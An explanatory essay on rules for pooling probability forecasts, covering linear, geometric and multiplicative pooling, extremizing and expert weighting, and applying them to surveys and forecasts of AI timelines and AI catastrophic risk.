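Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend upco by considering how pooling one probability affects your other opinions. Suppose you also give candidate Y, in another race, a 50% chance of winning, and give a 30% chance that both X and Y win. A second columnist gives Y 60%. After reading each column, you pool your probability for that candidate with the columnist's, then update your other probabilities while keeping fixed those conditional on that candidate winning or losing. If you average,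 Y ends up at 59% when you read about X first and at 63% when you read about Y first. With upco, Y ends up at 72% in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always passes this test and meets four other conditions. The rule must treat the two people alike, and a slight change in one report must never make the pooled probability jump. Two reports of 50% must give 50%. If one person reports 50%, the pooled probability must rise as the other person's report rises. They don't claim that upco is always best. For instance, the requirement to treat the two people alike doesn't make sense if one knows more than the other.

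Averaging your 90% with a peer's 60% lowers your probability to 75%, while upco raises it to 93%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect of upco "synergy" and argue that it is often reasonable. If your peer started at 50% and found a little independent evidence for the event, you now have more evidence for it than before. But if your peer has seen all your evidence, plus something that counts against the event, your confidence should fall. You can't tell which case you are in from the two probabilities alone.

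Upco also has a problem when people pool repeatedly. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same opinions about a coin's bias and then toss it separately. If one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in 100, the geometric pool of their opinions is what one person would believe after 50 heads in 100 tosses, which is the right proportion of heads but only half the data. If all biases were equally likely at the start, upco gives the correct result, equivalent to 100 heads in 200. But suppose they pool after every toss, and one sees heads then tails while the other sees tails twice. Upco counts the first pair of tosses again in the second round, so they end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses when they really saw one in four. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion right however often they pool.

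### Why averages are underconfident

In the example of two experts with independent evidence who each say either 90% or 10%, the average is underconfident even though both experts are perfectly calibrated. Both say 90% in 41% of cases. The average is then 90%, but the event happens 98.8% of the time. When both say 10%, the event happens 1.2% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct.

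Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one of them has positive weight. They recommend correcting the average with an adjustable curve, the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution.

A simpler correction is extremizing, which multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above one. If two experts both report 90%, a factor of 1.5 raises the pool from 90% to 96.4%, and a factor of 2 raises it to 98.8%. With a prior of 50%, a factor equal to the number of experts turns the geometric pool into the multiplicative pool. If the experts share some of their evidence, a smaller factor makes sense. The standard formula moves forecasts away from 50%, but in theory they should move away from the prior. With a prior of 95%, extremizing two reports of 90% by a factor of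 2 gives 98.8%, but the right answer is 81%.

In a 2014 paper, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. First, random errors near the ends of the probability scale don't cancel out when forecasts are averaged. If the right forecast is 95%, someone can be at most five points too high but up to 95 points too low. Two people who miss by equal amounts in opposite directions in log-odds might say 81% and 98.8%, which average to only 90%. The median avoids this problem, and averaging log-odds arguably does too. The second reason applies to all of these methods. Sensible forecasters know that they lack some of the relevant information, so they stay closer to 50%. The group as a whole has more information than any one member, so its forecast should be further from 50%.

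### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by using the wrong rule. They simulated situations in which they knew the correct probability. In one, two sources have independent evidence and a prior of 50%. In another, each source answers a different, equally likely reading of an ambiguous question, so the correct probability is the average of theirs. In a third, two overconfident sources with independent evidence both report twice the log-odds that their evidence supports, so averaging the log-odds exactly cancels the exaggeration. The table gives each rule's excess log score, in bits per question, compared with a forecaster who knows the correct probability.

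| Situation | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

If the evidence were independent, a gambler who bet at even odds using the linear pool would have about half as much money after ten rounds as one who used the right rule. In these three situations, the geometric pool has the smallest worst-case loss, 0.070 bits, but a different rule could do better in other situations.

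Tammet and colleagues also looked for the best extremizing factor for two calibrated sources. It was 2 when their evidence was independent and 1 when it was identical. When each source had one shared and one private observation, the best factor was only 1.2, and the loss was still 0.044 bits per question. No single factor fits this case, because the right adjustment depends on what the sources observed each time. A factor fitted to past questions is therefore an average over many situations.

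They point out that most studies of language models' confidence compare voting with various kinds of averaging and pick the method that scores best on a benchmark, without modelling how much the answers depend on one another. Many benchmarks only count right and wrong answers. With two reports, the linear, geometric and simple multiplicative pools always fall on the same side of 50%, so they get the same score on such a benchmark.

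### Scores on real questions

In an experiment David Seaver published in 1978, eleven groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions. The arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds scored about the same. But the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules usually give similar results.

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) used a much larger dataset, with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions on geopolitics. The extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of the methods they compared. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a post that summarizes the study, the forecasts didn't follow the statistical distribution that the researchers had assumed, but the method evidently worked anyway. The post also says the best extremizing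 factor was between 1.16 and 3.92, a range too wide to help much in choosing a factor for new questions.

An informal analysis of 847 resolved yes/no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, also favoured the geometric mean of odds. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The analysis scored each rule with equal weights and with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent favoured | Log, recent favoured |
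|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score but made the log score clearly worse, which suggests it made some wrong forecasts far too confident. Metaculus forecasters seem to have been underconfident before 2020 and better calibrated afterwards, so a factor that helped on the older questions could easily hurt on the newer ones. A smaller factor might also have done better.

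Weighting made more difference than the choice of formula. When recent forecasts got more weight, even the arithmetic mean beat every rule with equal weights. Metaculus's own forecast, which also took account of forecasters' track records, did better still, with a Brier score of 0.110 and a log score of 0.359. However, those scores cover only 722 of the questions, so the comparison is not exact, and Metaculus's advantage later disappeared.

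### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model", set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, is a way to choose weights when the experts have no track record. It works for quantities such as the failure rate of a valve. The experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity of interest, and do the same for test questions from the same field whose answers only the organizers know.

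The calibration score compares the expert's percentiles with the true answers. In the long run, 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray from these proportions by chance at least as far as this expert did. With 20 test questions, a calibrated expert should have about two answers outside the 5th to 95th percentile range. An expert with four answers below the range, four above it, and the rest split evenly around the median would score about 0.006.

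The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a spread-out background distribution. It rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could be well calibrated but give ranges too wide to be useful. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff. The organizers choose the cutoff that gives the pooled forecast the highest product of the two scores on the test questions, then use the weights in a linear pool. Calibration usually matters much more than information, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands.

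Using the same test questions to set the weights and to evaluate the pool can make the pool look better than it is. In 2008, Robert Clemen re-examined 14 studies by leaving out one test question at a time, calculating the weights from the rest and forecasting the missing answer. He found that performance weights had no significant advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the pool used to forecast that question.

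Colson and Cooke (2017) instead used 80% of the test questions to set the weights and the other 20% to score the pool, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Their advantage came from information, which was about twice as high as with equal weights, while calibration on the held-out questions was worse. Whether Cooke's model is better therefore depends on how much calibration one would give up for narrower ranges. The test also used the same product of scores that the model is designed to maximize.

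### A pool for each scoring rule

Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2021) showed that the choice of scoring rule can determine the pool. They compared the pool's penalty with the average of the experts' penalties, which is the expected penalty from following an expert chosen at random. For each suitable scoring rule, they found the pool with the largest guaranteed improvement on this average. To calculate it, we transform each probability with a function derived from the scoring rule, take the weighted average and transform back. The function leaves probabilities unchanged for the Brier score, which gives the linear pool, and converts them to log-odds for the log score, which gives the geometric pool.

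The earlier dam example, with forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, illustrates this. The table shows how much each pool improves on the average expert, so higher numbers are better.

| Pool and score | Dam fails | Dam stands |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Brier | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Geometric, Brier | −0.075 | 0.0049 |
| Linear, log | 1.62 | 0.0014 |
| Geometric, log | 0.043 | 0.043 |

Each pool's score under its own scoring rule improves by the same amount whether the dam fails or stands. The linear pool's log score improves far more than the geometric pool's if the dam fails, but barely improves if it stands. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that the penalty is a convex function of the weights when the pool matches the scoring rule. This makes it practical to learn good weights as results come in, because an algorithm that gradually improves them can't get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

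The guarantee concerns the worst case, so we can't use it to predict which pool will score better on typical questions. On Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean of probabilities even on the Brier score. The guarantee also doesn't account for separate evidence. If two experts both say 90%, the linear and geometric pools also give 90% and score exactly as well as the average expert, even when the experts' combined evidence supports 98.8%.

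## Pooled forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk

Experts disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, and by a factor of a hundred or more about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. As a result, linear and geometric pooling can produce very different forecasts. Most of these questions will stay open for decades, so forecasters can't use past scores to tell which method is more accurate.

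### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It included two questions about full automation: when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do the same for every occupation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for three horizons, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

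The survey's organizers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to estimate that person's probability for any year. They then took the arithmetic mean of these probabilities for each year, which is a linear pool with equal weights. In the 2023 survey, the pooled probability reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The two questions are similar enough that the dates should be close together, so the 69-year gap is a sign of how unstable the answers are.

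Adamczewski (2024) repeated the analysis with different methods in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used curves that pass through every answer, but this hardly changed the pooled result.

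Replacing the mean with the median made more difference. The median gives lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, so it puts more of its probability in the middle. The median is also lower than the mean for early years in the raw answers from the people who gave probabilities, without any fitted curves.

| Question and horizon | Mean (linear pool) | Median |
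|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| All tasks, 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| All tasks, 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| All occupations, 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| All occupations, 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| All occupations, 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

For occupations, most people gave very low probabilities for the next few decades, but a minority gave high ones and pulled up the mean. For tasks, the choice between mean and median matters less. Linear interpolation between the answers puts the mean at 50% after about 35 years, compared with 40 for the median. The form of the question mattered more. Among the people who gave years instead of probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years.

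Adamczewski's preferred estimate also merges the two questions, so its dates don't show the effect of the median alone.

| Estimate | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's table has 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Merging the questions with a linear pool would also have given a 50% date between 2047 and 2110, so the move from 2047 to 2073 should not be credited to the median. But a linear pool of the first two curves could not have reached 80% before 2110, because both are below 80% until then. Its 20% date could not have been later than 2051, so the gap between the two dates would have been at least 59 years. The median's 55-year gap must therefore come from the change of pooling rule, apart from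 the small effect of the new curves.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. An advantage of the median is that taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, which isn't true of the mean. The median number of years until a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people gave enormous numbers.

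### Zeros, ones and capped answers

Adamczewski finds the geometric mean of odds appealing in theory, provided that extreme forecasts should be taken at face value. But it didn't work on this survey, because in almost any year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, where this method breaks down.

Part of this problem comes from how computers store numbers. They can represent a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but they round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so very high probabilities get rounded to 1 sooner than very low ones get rounded to 0. Better software could fix that, but many respondents also entered 0% or 100% themselves. They may have meant "very unlikely" or "almost certain", but the formula's result depends on how unlikely or how certain.

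One solution is to cap the answers, for instance by raising those below 1% to 1% and lowering those above 99% to 99%. Adamczewski tried several caps and found that the result depended heavily on the cap, so he didn't use this method for the main estimate. With caps at about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matched the linear pool. So for these data, using the linear pool is much like treating a forecast of 0.1% as 10%. Adamczewski considers such a cap extreme because half of the respondents had been asked for the years in which their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

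### More recent timelines

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave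 a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which makes them easy to misread. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 80% × 50% = 40%, and the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error involving a similarly framed question.

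The institute takes the median across panelists separately for each figure, so the range from 2039 to 2065 mostly describes a typical panelist's uncertainty and largely leaves out disagreement between panelists. That could be a big omission, because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each account for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The variance of a linear pool is the sum of these two components, so if they are equal, its standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical panelist. A geometric pool of bell curves with equal standard deviations would leave out the disagreement, much as the medians do.

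### Two groups and one risk

The choice of pooling rule matters even more for forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute also organized an adversarial collaboration in which people concerned about AI risk worked with sceptics to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. With equal weights, the linear pool of these medians is 10.1% and the geometric pool is 1.7%.

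| Forecasts and weights | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12%, equal weights | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Sceptics' figure halved to 0.06% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Concerned group's figure halved to 10% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Original figures, 3/4 weight on concerned group | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Original figures, 3/4 weight on sceptics | 5.1% | 0.5% |

The linear pool is close to half the concerned group's forecast, and would still be 10% if the sceptics lowered theirs to one in a million. The geometric pool is about equally sensitive to both groups' forecasts, so it depends on whether the sceptics really mean 0.12% rather than 0.06%, and few people can judge such small probabilities that precisely.

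The pooled forecast also depends heavily on the weights. Switching from one set of unequal weights to the other changes the linear pool by a factor of three and the geometric pool by a factor of nearly 14. The geometric pool would match the equally weighted linear pool only if the concerned group got about 85% of the weight. Equal weights have no special justification here, because the organizers picked the participants for their opposing views, and the size of each camp is not evidence of how likely it is to be right.

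### People and possible worlds

A 2022 entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization, applied the geometric mean of odds to simulated estimates of AI risk. The author surveyed 42 people about a series of steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe, such as people failing to contain a misbehaving AI. The author then simulated 5,000 combinations of answers and multiplied the probabilities in each. The geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 results corresponds to a risk of 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 9.7%. The essay used 1.6% as its headline figure and argued that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

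A smaller example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and for each step one respondent says 90% and another says 10%. The four combinations of their answers give risks of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The arithmetic mean of these risks is 25%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%. Multiplying several uncertain numbers produces many small results and a few large ones, and the geometric mean gives the large ones much less influence than the arithmetic mean does.

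Critics objected that the simulated combinations are possibilities, and that the law of total probability determines how to average them. If we don't know which of several possible worlds we live in, the overall chance of a catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of its chances in each world, weighted by the probability of being in that world. For example, if one of two coins always lands heads and the other lands heads 1% of the time, a coin picked at random has a 50.5% chance of landing heads.

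Defenders replied that the geometric mean of odds has done better on real forecasts, as it did in the Metaculus comparison. But that evidence comes from pooling forecasts that people actually made, whereas most of the 5,000 combinations mix answers from different people, and it may be that nobody holds any of them. In the two-step example, if one respondent gave 90% for both steps and the other gave 10% for both, their real forecasts were 81% and 1%, and the linear pool is 41%. If each gave 90% for one step and 10% for the other, both forecasts were 9%, and any pool that preserves unanimity also gives 9%. The simulation produces the same four combinations in both cases because it discards which respondent gave which answer.

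The geometric result also depends on whether we pool before or after combining the steps. If we pool the answers to each step first, both steps get 50% and the risk is 25%, twice the figure from pooling the combinations. The arithmetic mean is 25% in both orders. So the critics are right about the 1.6%, but 9.7% may still be a poor estimate of the risk, because it relies on the 42 respondents' answers and on the assumption that the steps can be mixed freely.

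A decision maker should average probabilities arithmetically over the ways the world might be. Suppose a government is considering a measure that would completely prevent an AI catastrophe. If it thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, the measure has a 10.1% chance of preventing one. Using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.7%, would undervalue the measure by a factor of six. However, if two groups forecast 20% and 0.12%, neither number has to be right. Each may be a noisy estimate based on much the same evidence, with the best estimate somewhere in between. The government first has to decide what the forecasts are evidence of, and a geometric pool may be a reasonable shortcut at that stage. Once it has its own probabilities for the different possible worlds, it should average over them arithmetically.

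The essay's practical advice doesn't depend on the geometric mean. If some plausible worlds are very dangerous and others are quite safe, it's worth spending money to find out which kind we live in, even if 9.7% is the right number for today's decisions.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

One way to choose between the two groups is to give more weight to people with better track records. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a partial test of this idea. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that 169 experts and superforecasters forecast existential and catastrophic risks from June to October 2022, in four stages that included group discussion.

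In 2025, the institute scored the short-run questions whose answers were known by then. The median forecasts beat individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, so pooling helped. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate with their views on long-run risk.

This last result makes track records much less useful for settling the disagreement. With n people, a weighted average of their forecasts equals the plain average plus n times the covariance between the weights and the forecasts. If weights based on accuracy are uncorrelated with the forecasts, the covariance is zero and the two averages are equal. The same formula applies to log-odds, so it also covers the geometric pool. Some people's records may still deserve more trust than others', but giving those people more weight in this tournament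 would not have favoured either side. We also don't know whether skill at forecasting a few years ahead carries over to forecasting the rest of the century.

Weights can't correct an error that everyone shares either. If every forecaster underestimates AI progress, so does every weighted average of their forecasts. Some signs suggest that forecasters are still underestimating it. In the April to May 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would take. The expert median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

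### Current estimates of catastrophic risk

The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, covered a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probabilities that AI will cause such a catastrophe, assuming slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

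The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts from language models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that shows the unweighted median of four leading models' forecasts. The figures below are from 10 September 2026. The same publication gives the panel's probabilities without any assumption about progress.

| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
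|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The first two rows are forecasts for different possible worlds, so anyone who wants to combine them should use an arithmetic mean. For example, someone who accepts both figures for 2100 and thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely and the only possibilities should put the risk at 6%. The geometric mean of odds would give 4.5%.

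Taking the median across people can hide a long tail of high forecasts. Suppose five panelists give 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is 5% and the geometric pool is 4.0%, but the linear pool is 15.2%. The panel's median of 5% by 2100 could therefore be consistent with a much higher linear pool, but we can't determine how much higher from the median alone.

The pooling rule hardly matters for the language models. Their four forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so those two sum to 12%. The linear pool is (1.5 + 12 + 7.5) / 4, or about 5.3%, and the geometric pool is about 4.5% whatever the exact middle values are. The median and both pools are more than twice the expert panel's 2%.

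It is harder to say how much weight the models deserve. The institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions. That is a good short-run record, but the tournament gives little reason to think that short-run accuracy predicts accuracy about long-run risk. The four models also come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably learned from much of the same text. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had studied the question separately, and extremizing their pooled forecast as though their evidence were independent would be a mistake.

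Surveys of what researchers want are easier to summarize than forecasts, but they don't provide a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could hold that view while estimating the risk at 1% or 50%, depending on how they weigh the possible harm against the benefits of faster development.
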